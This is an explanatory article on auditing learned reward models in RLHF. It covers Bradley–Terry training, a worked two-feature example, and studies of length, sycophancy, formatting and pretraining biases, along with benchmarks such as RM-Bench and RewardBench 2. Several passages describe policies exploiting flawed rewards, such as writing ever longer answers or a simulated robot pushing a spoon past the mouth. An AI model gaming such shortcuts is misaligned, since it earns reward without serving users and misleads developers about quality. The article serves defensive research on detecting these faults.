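# Auditing learned reward models for spurious shortcuts and unreliability outside their training data

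## What a reward model is and two ways it can mislead

A reward model is a learned function that takes an answer, usually along with its prompt, and returns a numerical score. Developers train it on comparisons in which people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training adjusts the function until the marked answers tend to get the higher scores. The developers then use the scores to train another language model, called the policy, or to choose among its answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they find more helpful.

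A reward model can mislead its users in two ways. First, it can give good answers high scores for the wrong reason. For example, if the better answers in the training data were mostly longer, length alone may raise the score. Second, it can give meaningless scores to prompts and answers unlike those in its training data. Users can't tell this from the score, because the model returns a number for any text. An audit checks for both faults, preferably before anyone trains a policy on the scores.

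### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, with one labelled as better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an early language model trained with a reward model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The contractors who produced the training labels agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so no reward model could have matched all of them.

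To get from pairs to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a rule that makes the probability of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between the two rewards. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed labels most probable, which amounts to minimising the loss

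$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big],$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and the average runs over the preference pairs. A pair with a gap of 2 in the right direction costs about 0.13; the same gap in the wrong direction costs about 2.13. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole exercise as logistic regression on reward differences.

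The function $r_\theta$ is a language model with a small change. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the common design adds a linear layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. The score is therefore a weighted sum of the features the model encodes at that point, some of which have little to do with quality.

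The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, and a reward of 3.1 has no meaning on its own. OpenAI had to set a zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that answers written by its labellers averaged 0.

The loss also includes no information about why the labeller preferred an answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes this its main criticism of Bradley–Terry training, because a feature that many winning answers share can gain weight on every prompt, including those where it is irrelevant. The paper gives the example of mathematics, where a scoring function may be unable to check whether a solution is right but can easily recognise a detailed one, so it can end up using detail as a proxy for correctness.

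### How the scores shape a policy

In the standard form of RLHF, the policy $\pi$ writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developers maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the model it started from, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to that model and leaves the optimiser less freedom to increase reward. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy that moves far enough can find bad answers that score well.

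Developers also use the scores without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N answers and keep the one with the highest reward. In rejection sampling, they filter a large batch of answers by reward and train the policy to imitate those that remain. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) adds another use, automated red-teaming, which is the machine search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour. An error in the reward model can affect all of these uses.

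Preference-based reward models are no longer the only source of reward in this kind of training. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, and recent training recipes rely heavily on such checks. DeepSeek's published recipe for its R1 model still uses preference reward models in the last stage, for general requests that no program can grade. It is hard to say how much the leading closed models depend on preference reward models, since their developers have not released the full details.

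### Objectives inferred from behaviour

Sometimes an auditor has no reward model to examine, perhaps because the developer has kept it private. The auditor can then try to infer a reward function from the policy's observed behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. The reward function that this method attributes to the model is called an inferred objective.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, apply this to language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They generate continuations of the same prompts from a baseline model and an "expert" version that RLHF has made less toxic. For each prompt, they treat the expert's continuation as the preferred answer and the baseline's as the rejected one. They then fit a linear reward over fixed text features to these pairs, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as above. They trained the expert themselves with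 a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they know what the method should recover.

The mathematics is nearly the same in both cases, but a human label records a person's judgement of two answers, while an expert–baseline label records only which model wrote which text. If the expert's continuations happened to be shorter for reasons unrelated to toxicity, the inferred reward could well favour short texts.

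Findings about a reward model also carry different weight from findings about an inferred objective. A reward model is a function that people actually run, so an auditor can input an answer and see its score. An inferred objective is a hypothesis about a model, so if it rewards something odd, the cause may be the model or the inference.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose a reward model scores an answer using a weighted sum of just two features, correctness and length. Its training data consist of 100 preference pairs, each containing a correct, longer answer and a wrong, shorter one. Length is encoded three times as strongly as correctness, so the answers in every pair differ by 1 in correctness and 3 in length, a feature difference of (1, 3). Labellers choose the correct, longer answer in 88 pairs.

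A preference rate of 88% corresponds to a reward gap of about 2, so any weights that satisfy

$$w_{\text{correct}} + 3\,w_{\text{length}} = 2$$

fit the data equally well. There are infinitely many, and the training procedure settles which of them the reward model gets. Gradient descent that starts from zero moves the weights, at every step, by some multiple of (1, 3), because all the pairs point in that direction. The weights come to rest at (0.2, 0.6). These are also the smallest weights that fit, measured by the sum of their squares.

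Theorists have established the same behaviour for linear regression. Gunasekar and colleagues (2018) note in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that when a least-squares problem has many exact solutions, gradient descent converges to the smallest one. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives a slightly more general version, in which gradient descent converges to the solution closest to the starting point. The example uses a logistic loss, but the argument still applies because the 12 dissenting labels keep the best-fitting gap finite.

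With these weights, length contributes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to the gap and correctness contributes 0.2. In a new pair where the correct answer is the shorter one, the feature difference is (1, −3), the gap is 0.2 − 1.8 = −1.6, and the predicted probability of preferring the correct answer is about 0.17. The table compares this reward model with two others that fit the 100 pairs just as well, one using only correctness and the other only length.

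| Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Probability of preferring the correct answer when it is longer | The same when it is shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out pairs, which they set aside before training. Here that check cannot distinguish the three reward models in the table. Held-out pairs of the same kind as the training pairs all have the feature difference (1, 3), and the models agree exactly on those. They have the same accuracy, and their predicted probabilities match the labellers' choices equally well, no matter how many such pairs are tested. Distinguishing the models requires a pair in which correctness and length are not linked in this way.

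Evaluating a model with the labellers whose judgements trained it has a related weakness, because a good result shows only that the model fits those judgements. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on RLHF for language models, calls such evaluation "perilous".

The example shows both faults. The reward model relies on a spurious shortcut, since length raises the reward without making the answer better. It also fails on a pair unlike any in its training data, where the correct answer was never the shorter one. Each fault can also occur alone. A reward model may score text in an unfamiliar language erratically without any single feature causing the errors. And if labellers prefer long answers, their preference can enter the training data and lead the model to overrate long answers even on familiar prompts.

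Optimisation tends to combine the two problems. In the example, an increase of 3 in length earns nine times as much reward as being correct, so a policy trained to maximise reward will write longer and longer answers, moving outside the training data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports this in simulated robots. One robot had to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. Nearly all the training examples approached the mouth from the front, and the learned reward depended on the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth instead of the distance between them. The two measures agree in front of the face, but the reward based on the signed difference keeps rising once the spoon passes the mouth, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

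The learned reward for this task ranked 97.6% of held-out pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded in only 60% of attempts, against 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. On a second task, scratching an itch on a person's arm, held-out accuracy was 92.8%, and the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded in 1% of attempts, against 97% for the one trained on the true reward. Tien and colleagues could rule out a failure of the optimiser because the learned reward scored the failing policies higher than the good ones. Their labels came from a known reward function and their inputs were short lists of physical quantities, so the results are little guide to error rates in language models, but they show that high held-out accuracy does not guarantee that a reward model will train a good policy.

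The example is extreme because its two features always occur together in training. Adding a few pairs with a short correct answer, labelled at the same 88% rate, would move the best-fitting weights to (2, 0). Real preference data contain plenty of such pairs, but *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) suggests that they often don't solve the problem. Its experiments used artificial classification data with two features, and varied how well each feature predicted the label and how strongly the input encoded it. Linear models were relatively unbiased. Networks with even one nonlinear hidden layer favoured the strongly encoded feature, and with a large enough difference in encoding they relied on it even when it was the worse predictor.

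Length can also mislead large reward models, which are deep nonlinear networks. Fein and colleagues found significant length biases in all five reward models they tested. The oldest favoured long answers, as expected. The developers of several newer models had selected the training data to remove that preference, but these models penalised length enough to rank short wrong answers above long correct ones.

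### What an auditor can see

How easily an auditor could find the fault in the two-feature example depends on their access to the model. An auditor who can only obtain scores can still submit any answer. Two comparisons would be enough here, one with the correct answer longer and one with it shorter, because the score gaps of 2 and −1.6 determine both weights. But the auditor would first have to suspect length, and a real reward model has thousands of internal features and no list of their meanings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that access to outputs, which it calls black-box access, should be the minimum for any audit, partly because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited.

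An auditor with access to the weights and internal activations can look for the feature inside the model. In the example, the auditor would read off the 0.2 and the 0.6. In a real reward model, Fein and colleagues take the difference between the average activations for wordy and concise versions of correct answers as the direction that encodes length, then remove that direction to see how the scores change. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that such access permits stronger attacks and more thorough interpretation than queries alone.

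Auditors with access to a reward model's weights typically do not have its training data, which can show things that the weights cannot. An auditor with the 100 pairs could find that the correct answer is never the shorter one, and so know without seeing any scores that nothing in the data separates correctness from length. Many solutions would fit those pairs, though, and the auditor could not tell from the data alone which one the model had learned.

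An auditor with both the reward model and its training data can trace a fault to its source. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) starts from a reward model that relies on surface cues that predict the chosen answer in its training data. For each training pair, the method estimates how giving that pair more weight would change the model's errors on different parts of a benchmark. It then computes a new weight for every pair and retrains the model with those weights.

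### An early audit

Michaud, Gleave and Russell made an early case for such audits in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). To their knowledge, they were the first to apply neural network interpretability methods to reward functions. They argued for examining the reward as well as the policy because, when a trained policy misbehaves, it is often unclear whether the reward was wrong or the optimiser did a poor job. They also expected objectives to stay simpler than policies, and so easier to check, as policies become more capable.

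They first studied a small grid in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. They fitted a reward function directly to the true rewards, which is much easier than learning from human comparisons. They then computed saliency maps, which show how strongly the output responds to each pixel. Computing the true reward requires the picture from before the agent's move, because the agent covers the goal when it arrives. But the learned function responded almost entirely to the picture from after the move.

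Michaud and colleagues therefore guessed that the function worked backwards, returning 0 if a goal was visible and 1 otherwise. They tested this with pictures they made by hand. When they deleted the goal, the function returned nearly 1, as if the agent had reached it. When they put two goals on the grid and the agent on one of them, it returned nearly 0. The function had closely matched the true reward on ordinary games.

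In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward responded most consistently to the on-screen score. In Breakout it responded to the ball, apparently because the score there updates one step too late to be useful. Hiding the score made the Seaquest rewards much noisier but left the Breakout rewards unchanged.

Some of these faults did little harm. On a grid with two goals, the learned reward gave badly wrong values, but a policy trained on it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. This is because a policy depends on how rewards compare with one another. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the best policy, but a change as small as swapping the scores of the best and second-best outcomes can alter it a good deal. Saliency maps do not distinguish between these two kinds of change.

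Michaud and colleagues warn that the reversed rule could still be unsafe, because the learned reward would send the agent straight to any object in the grid that deleted all the goals. They also caution that their methods can expose problems but are not guaranteed to, so engineers should not take a false sense of security from a test that finds none.

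## What makes a feature a spurious shortcut

Length is a spurious shortcut for a reward model if lengthening an answer raises its reward without making the answer better by the standard the developers intended. Finding that the model gives long answers high scores does not show this, because long answers may tend to be better. Finding that lengthening an answer raises its reward does not show it either, because the added text may have improved the answer.

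### Correlation, cause and fault

In the two-feature example, the correct answer was always the longer one. The reward model with a weight of 2 on correctness and 0 on length therefore gives the longer answer in each of those pairs 2 more points of reward. The longer answer always gets the higher reward, even though adding words to an answer does not change its score.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) warns of the same mistake in audits of real reward models. Subtracting the average reward of answers that lack a feature from the average for answers that have it is the obvious way to measure the feature's effect, but the result also includes the effects of other features that occur with it. If the strongly negative texts in a dataset also contain more typos, for example, the difference can show a large effect of sentiment even for a reward model that does not respond to sentiment.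 A larger dataset does not help, because the typos accompany the negative texts there too.

Reber and colleagues instead define the effect as an average treatment effect, a quantity from the statistics of experiments:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big].$$

Here $X$ is a prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are two versions of one answer, identical except that only $Y(1)$ has the feature. They form a counterfactual pair. Ordinary datasets rarely contain such pairs, so auditors usually have a language model rewrite existing answers, though the rewrites are imperfect.

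The result also depends on which answers the auditor starts from. Adding a feature to answers that lack it can change the reward by a different amount than removing it from answers that have it, and Reber and colleagues see no reason to expect the two amounts to match. An auditor who worries that a policy will learn to add the feature should care most about the effect of adding it.

### A two-part definition

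Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, combine this causal measure with a reference standard. For a feature $A$, they average over prompts $x$ and over counterfactual pairs, numbered $i$, of answers to each prompt:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[R(x, y^{i}_{A=1}) - R(x, y^{i}_{A=0})\big], \qquad J(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[J(x, y^{i}_{A=1}, y^{i}_{A=0})\big].$$

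$R(A)$ is the average reward that the feature adds. $J$ is a judge that returns 1 if it prefers the version with the feature, 0 if it prefers the other version and 0.5 for a tie, so $J(A)$ is the feature's win rate. The feature counts as a bias of the reward model if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$. In one batch of prompts about politics, for example, putting triple spaces between words raised the reward by 0.41 on average but had a win rate of 3%.

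Because $R(A)$ is an average, a few large differences can determine its sign. If a feature lowers the reward by 0.1 in nine pairs and raises it by 2 in the tenth, $R(A)$ is positive, at 0.11. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) instead counts how often the version with the feature gets the higher score, but this treats a difference of 0.1 the same as a difference of 2.

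The condition $R(A) > 0$ also covers only features that raise the reward. An auditor would therefore have to define the feature as brevity to catch the length penalty that Fein and colleagues found in some newer reward models.

The condition on the judge is strict. If the judge returns a tie whenever an answer ends with a polite stock phrase, $J(A)$ is exactly 0.5 and the phrase is not a bias under this definition, however large its effect on the reward. It is still a spurious shortcut in the broader sense used here, because it raises the reward without making the answer better, and a policy could learn to add it to every answer.

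The definition also misses features that deserve some reward but get too much. If the judge slightly prefers answers with headings, $J(A)$ is above 0.5 and the definition doesn't count headings as spurious, even if the reward model weights them more heavily than a factual correction. Detecting this requires varying two features at once, as Fein and colleagues do with length and correctness.

### Choosing the reference standard

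The judge is a substitute for people, whose judgements are expensive to collect. Wang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, and expected the choice of model to matter little as long as the judge was capable and broadly shared human values.

There is some reason to doubt this. Bharadwaj and colleagues made counterfactual pairs for five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and took the majority vote. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. With judges like these, $J(A)$ would be about 0.8, and a reward model that favoured sycophancy would pass. Even the human votes would barely settle the matter, because a win rate of one half is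 on the boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model that the experiment did not include, may do better.

A judge can also raise a false alarm by penalizing something harmless. Wang and colleagues guard against this by reading the final list of candidates and dropping any that people wouldn't mind. This check can't recover a shortcut that both the judge and the reward model favor, because the procedure discards features the judge favors before anyone reads the list.

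If human judges like the same superficial features as the labellers who produced the training data, they will approve those features too. When an answer can be checked, correctness is a standard that does not depend on taste. Fein and colleagues use this standard in most of their tests, which largely limits those tests to questions with verifiable answers.

### Hard cases

Many features improve some answers and spoil others. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) contains a formal model that helps to sort these cases. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* builds the fitted reward from causal attributes $c_i(x,y)$, which depend on the prompt and the answer together, and spurious attributes $s_j(y)$, which depend on the answer alone:

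$$r_{\text{fit}}(x,y) = \sum_i a_i\, c_i(x,y) + \sum_j b_j\, s_j(y) + \text{(products of two attributes)}.$$

Every term involving a spurious attribute has a coefficient of zero in the true reward. "Contains a list" depends only on the answer. A reward model may properly reward "lists the steps when the question asks for steps", which also depends on the question.

Wang and colleagues measured how lists affect the scores of Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture, bold text was the only one of seven formatting features that raised scores. On 64 requests for how-to guides, lists also raised them strongly. A test on the broad mixture alone would have missed this effect, which is one reason Wang and colleagues work topic by topic. The effect is not a fault in itself, because a numbered list suits a set of instructions. Bharadwaj and colleagues found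 that models chose the structured version in almost 90% of their pairs. Yet structure was the feature on which reward models disagreed least with the human majority, because people usually chose the structured version too.

Length is a harder case. A longer answer often contains more information, so a rule that length must never affect the reward would be too strict. Fein and colleagues ask only that length make no difference when correctness is held fixed. They use school mathematics problems, where a correct solution of about 170 words can grow to nearly 480 and remain correct. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct solution over a wrong one equally often at either length. The rule is harder to apply to open-ended writing, as Fein and colleagues acknowledge, because a request for an essay or advice may have no single correct answer to hold fixed.

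Another shortcut is rewarding agreement with the user whether or not the user is right. To test for it, they add a suggested answer to the user's message. The reward model should favour agreement every time the user is right and never when the user is wrong, so a single average over all users would mix deserved and undeserved reward. They use only questions on which the reward model already scores the correct answer highest without the suggestion, because on the others deferring to the user might be reasonable.

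Bharadwaj and colleagues use "sycophancy" differently, to mean excessive agreement with a user who has expressed an opinion. One of their prompts asks whether modern art isn't "just lazy compared to classical techniques". Such a question has no answer key, so they use readers' preferences as the standard. Two audits of sycophancy can therefore test different features against different standards.

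Expressions of uncertainty show why a single average may not be enough. Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model capable of the task should satisfy

$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I),$$

where $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, and $+U$ marks an added phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". Hedging should lower the reward of a correct answer and raise that of an incorrect one. A positive or negative $R(A)$ for hedging in general would say little about whether the reward model meets this condition.

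### Where shortcuts come from

One source of spurious shortcuts is the labellers' own taste. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the Skywork preference data, which developers have used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers had a list structure, the labellers chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The labellers may have liked lists and jargon, or the better answers may have happened to contain them.

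Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) formalise the latter explanation in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*. They divide the features of a prompt and answer into spurious ones, $z_s$, and generalisable ones, $z_g$. The intended reward depends only on $z_g$, but in the training data $z_s$ also predicts which answer won. A reward model that learns to use $z_s$ does much worse when that correlation no longer holds, as in the two-feature example. In their illustration, most winning answers in the training data agree with the user, so the reward model learns to reward agreement.

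Training can also strengthen a weak association. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterfactual pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

The language model on which a reward model is built is another source of shortcuts. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma model families. They used each reward model to score every token in its vocabulary (every word or word fragment it can process) as a one-word answer to a prompt. Earlier work with this method had compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favored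 variants of "Freedom".

Christian and colleagues tested the pattern on 54 prompts, using lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success") and communion (such as "friends"). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and ranked communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing ever. Before any reward training, the underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words.

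They then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the gap narrowed early in training and then stabilised without closing. In further runs on another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to remove most of the difference, and a gap remained between these models and ones built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family. The experiments show that the choice of base model affects reward independently of the labels. Whether that effect is a shortcut depends on the standard used to judge answers, and nobody has established whether "Love" or "Freedom" is the better answer.

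Reward models may also respond to the style of the models that wrote the training answers. Fein and colleagues found weak correlations between reward and how typical a text was of particular language models. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, reached a related result by studying memorisation. They trained the same small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of a preference dataset, so that each pair was in the training data 20 times and held out 5 times. For each pair, they computed

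$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair held out}\big],$$

where $y^+$ is the answer the person chose. A high value means that the reward model gets the pair right mainly when it has trained on it. Verhoeven and colleagues then looked for features of the pairs that predicted this value.

In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 language models, one of the strongest predictors was which models had written the two answers. The reward models never received the names, so they must have relied on traces in the text. They tended to favour answers from the models that people favoured. When a person had rejected an answer from a generally preferred model, the reward models often got the pair wrong unless they had trained on it. Some of this tendency may be legitimate, because better models write better answers.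 To show that style itself raises the reward, an auditor would need to change the style while keeping the content the same.

In the other dataset, Community, a strong predictor was whether the labeller had at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these labellers had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or their topics. They conclude that the reward models memorise the recruitment wave through the labellers' prompts and preferences. These labellers may instead have had different preferences, which the other labellers' choices did not predict. In either case, the two-part definition does not apply to the recruitment wave, because it is not a feature of an answer that a rewrite could add or remove. Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal estimates, and note that five held-out runs per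 pair leave the measurements noisy.

### Shortcuts left open and shortcuts taught

Collecting more data removes some shortcuts and reinforces others. In the two-feature example, weights that used length and weights that ignored it fitted the data equally well. Suppose the developers add pairs of correct answers that differ only in length, again by 3. If labellers choose the longer answer half the time, the best-fitting weights become (2, 0) and the length shortcut disappears.

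If labellers choose the longer answer 73% of the time, the best-fitting weights are (1, 0.33). A short correct answer then scores the same as a long wrong one, and adding more pairs labelled this way won't correct the weights. The reward model learns the shortcut by accurately fitting the labellers' choices, which depart from the standard the developers intended.

Fein and colleagues make a related distinction between misgeneralisation, in which a reward model picks up a spurious correlation, and misspecification of the reward. However, they classify biases by whether a simple linear correction removes them, rather than by whether the labels support them.

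An auditor needs different evidence in the two cases. New human judgements on counterfactual pairs can expose a shortcut that the training data did not rule out, because people do not favour the feature when it is the only difference. But if the model learned the shortcut from the labellers' own preferences, new judges with the same tastes will favour the feature too. The auditor then needs a standard from outside the labels, such as an answer key or a written rule about what should count.

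Christian and colleagues found that reward models trained on identical labels gave different rewards when they started from different base models. The labels cannot explain these differences, so if they are shortcuts at all, they belong with the shortcuts that the labels leave open. As in the linear case, the result depends on where training starts.

A reward model may keep a shortcut even when its training data contain counterexamples. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models did well on unseen pairs when the preferred answer was the longer or more compliant one. When the preferred answer was brief or a refusal, the models tended to get the pair right only after training on it. They had apparently memorised the exceptions and kept the shortcut, so a low training error would not show that the shortcut was gone.

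Bharadwaj and colleagues' results help separate the two explanations for the popularity of lists and jargon. In the counterfactual pairs, which differed mainly in the feature, people favoured structure more strongly, and jargon less strongly, than in the training data. This suggests that people like lists for their own sake, while jargon had mostly accompanied answers that were better for other reasons. The evidence is only suggestive, because different people made the two sets of judgements and, as Bharadwaj and colleagues point out, a feature is more noticeable when little else differs.

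## Testing a suspected shortcut

An auditor who suspects that a reward model favours some feature can first check whether existing answers with that feature get higher scores. This takes little work, but it cannot separate the feature from whatever usually accompanies it. A benchmark can separate them by including comparisons in which the worse answer has the feature. The strongest tests change the feature within a single answer and score both versions.

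### Regression on existing answers

With one feature, the check is a simple correlation. With several, regression estimates how much reward goes with each feature when the other listed features stay the same. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, applied regression to Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, labelled every text for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the two "target" features, the ones the training was supposed to instil. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoiler" features that a reward model might pick up by accident. Revel and colleagues then fitted

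$$r(t_i) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t_i(\tau) + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $t_i$ is a prompt with one of its answers, and $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The constant $\alpha_i$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so differences between prompts do not affect the result. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ is the "feature imprint", the extra reward that goes with the feature when the other 18 features stay the same.

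One study compared two open-source reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one trained on three datasets and the other on those three plus Anthropic's. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the first and 2.09 in the second, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The second model's rewards ran from −8.5 to 6.2, so the imprint of harmlessness was about a seventh of that range. Eloquence still went with higher reward after the extra training, but that does not make it a shortcut, because eloquent answers may have been better in ways that none of the 19 labels recorded.

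In the two-feature example, the reward model gives correctness a weight of 0.2 and length a weight of 0.6, and the correct answer in every pair is longer by 3. An auditor who labels only correctness and regresses the reward on it will find that correctness adds 2 points, ten times its real weight, because that estimate includes the 1.8 points that come from length. Adding length to the regression does not help, because the two features change together in every pair, so infinitely many combinations of coefficients fit the scores exactly.

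Revel and colleagues deal with overlapping features by computing a variance inflation factor for each one,

$$V_\tau = \frac{1}{1 - R_\tau^2},$$

where $R_\tau^2$ is the share of the feature's variation that the other features predict. They drop any feature with a factor above 5, which means that the others predict more than 80% of its variation. Dropping it makes the remaining estimates more stable, but those estimates then absorb its effect. In the example, dropping length produces the misleading coefficient of 2. The check also cannot catch a feature that nobody labelled.

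The labels are a further weakness, since some changed when a different language model did the labelling. A labeller may also favour the same kinds of answer as the reward model. The second reward model gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected in 26% of pairs. Where GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured one answer, they agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but in only 34% of those that both ranked wrongly. Revel and colleagues suggest that the language models share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the human one. Noisy human labels could produce the same pattern, and many of the choices were close, since GPT-4 Turbo's target labels favoured neither answer in 73% of pairs.

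### Benchmarks that set style against substance

Regression depends on the mixture of features in existing answers, but benchmark designers can choose that mixture. *RM-Bench* (2024) does this for style, meaning features such as length and formatting. In its easy condition, the correct answer has the more elaborate style. In the normal condition the two styles match, and in the hard condition the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model whose scores depend only on substance should be about equally accurate in all three.

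The reward model from the two-feature example scores the correct answer 2 points higher than the wrong one when the correct answer is longer by 3, and 0.2 points higher when the lengths are equal. When the wrong answer is longer by 3, the correct answer scores 1.6 points lower. The model's accuracy would therefore be 100% in the easy and normal conditions and 0% in the hard one. Its 67% average could be mistaken for mediocre judgement, and testing only the normal condition would give it a perfect score.

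*RM-Bench* reports that even the best of nearly 40 reward models scored close to chance (50%) when style favoured the wrong answer. A score well below 50% would be stronger evidence of a shortcut. A model that cannot tell good answers from bad will score near 50%, but one that scores much lower must be responding to something that goes with the wrong answers.

The labels "easy" and "hard" are based on the assumption that reward models score elaborate answers higher. This was reasonable in 2024, but several newer models penalise length, so the easy condition may be the difficult one for them. An auditor should therefore check for differences between conditions in either direction, as well as the hard score.

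Developers now often rank reward models with a different benchmark, RewardBench 2. Most of its questions pair one good answer with three worse ones, so guessing would score about 25%. When Fein and colleagues wrote in 2026, an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model from Skywork led the public ranking, and the top five models were within about 5 percentage points of one another. The leader scored 89.4% in Fein and colleagues' own run, while an older OpenAssistant model, built on the small language model DeBERTa, scored 26.4%.

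RewardBench 2 does not vary style systematically as *RM-Bench* does, so its good answers may differ from its bad ones in style as well as substance. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, looked for such differences. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o propose surface patterns as one-line programs that return true or false for any text. They tested which patterns were associated with the labels on part of the data and kept those that were also associated with them on the rest. They ran the search separately on each of the benchmark's six subsets.

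| Subset | Pattern in the answer | Label it goes with | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | The phrase "step by step" | Chosen | 3.8 |
| Factuality | Section headers | Chosen | 2.8 |

The odds ratio divides the odds of the label when the pattern is present by the odds when it is absent, so a value of 1 means no association. In the Focus subset, answers of more than 300 words were rejected 82% of the time. Together with the odds ratio, this implies a rejection rate of about 42% for shorter answers. A reward model could therefore score higher on this subset just by penalising length. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns predicted the labels. That subset may contain no surface cues, or only cues that a one-line program cannot express.

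These results concern the benchmark's labels. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model uses the patterns, and their experiments on other tasks suggest that a model may not. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten surface patterns predicted the labels in the training data. Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o remove these patterns from examples without changing the correct label. By this test, BERT's predictions depended on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa's on only six. The one pattern that neither model was found to use had the highest odds ratio, 10.

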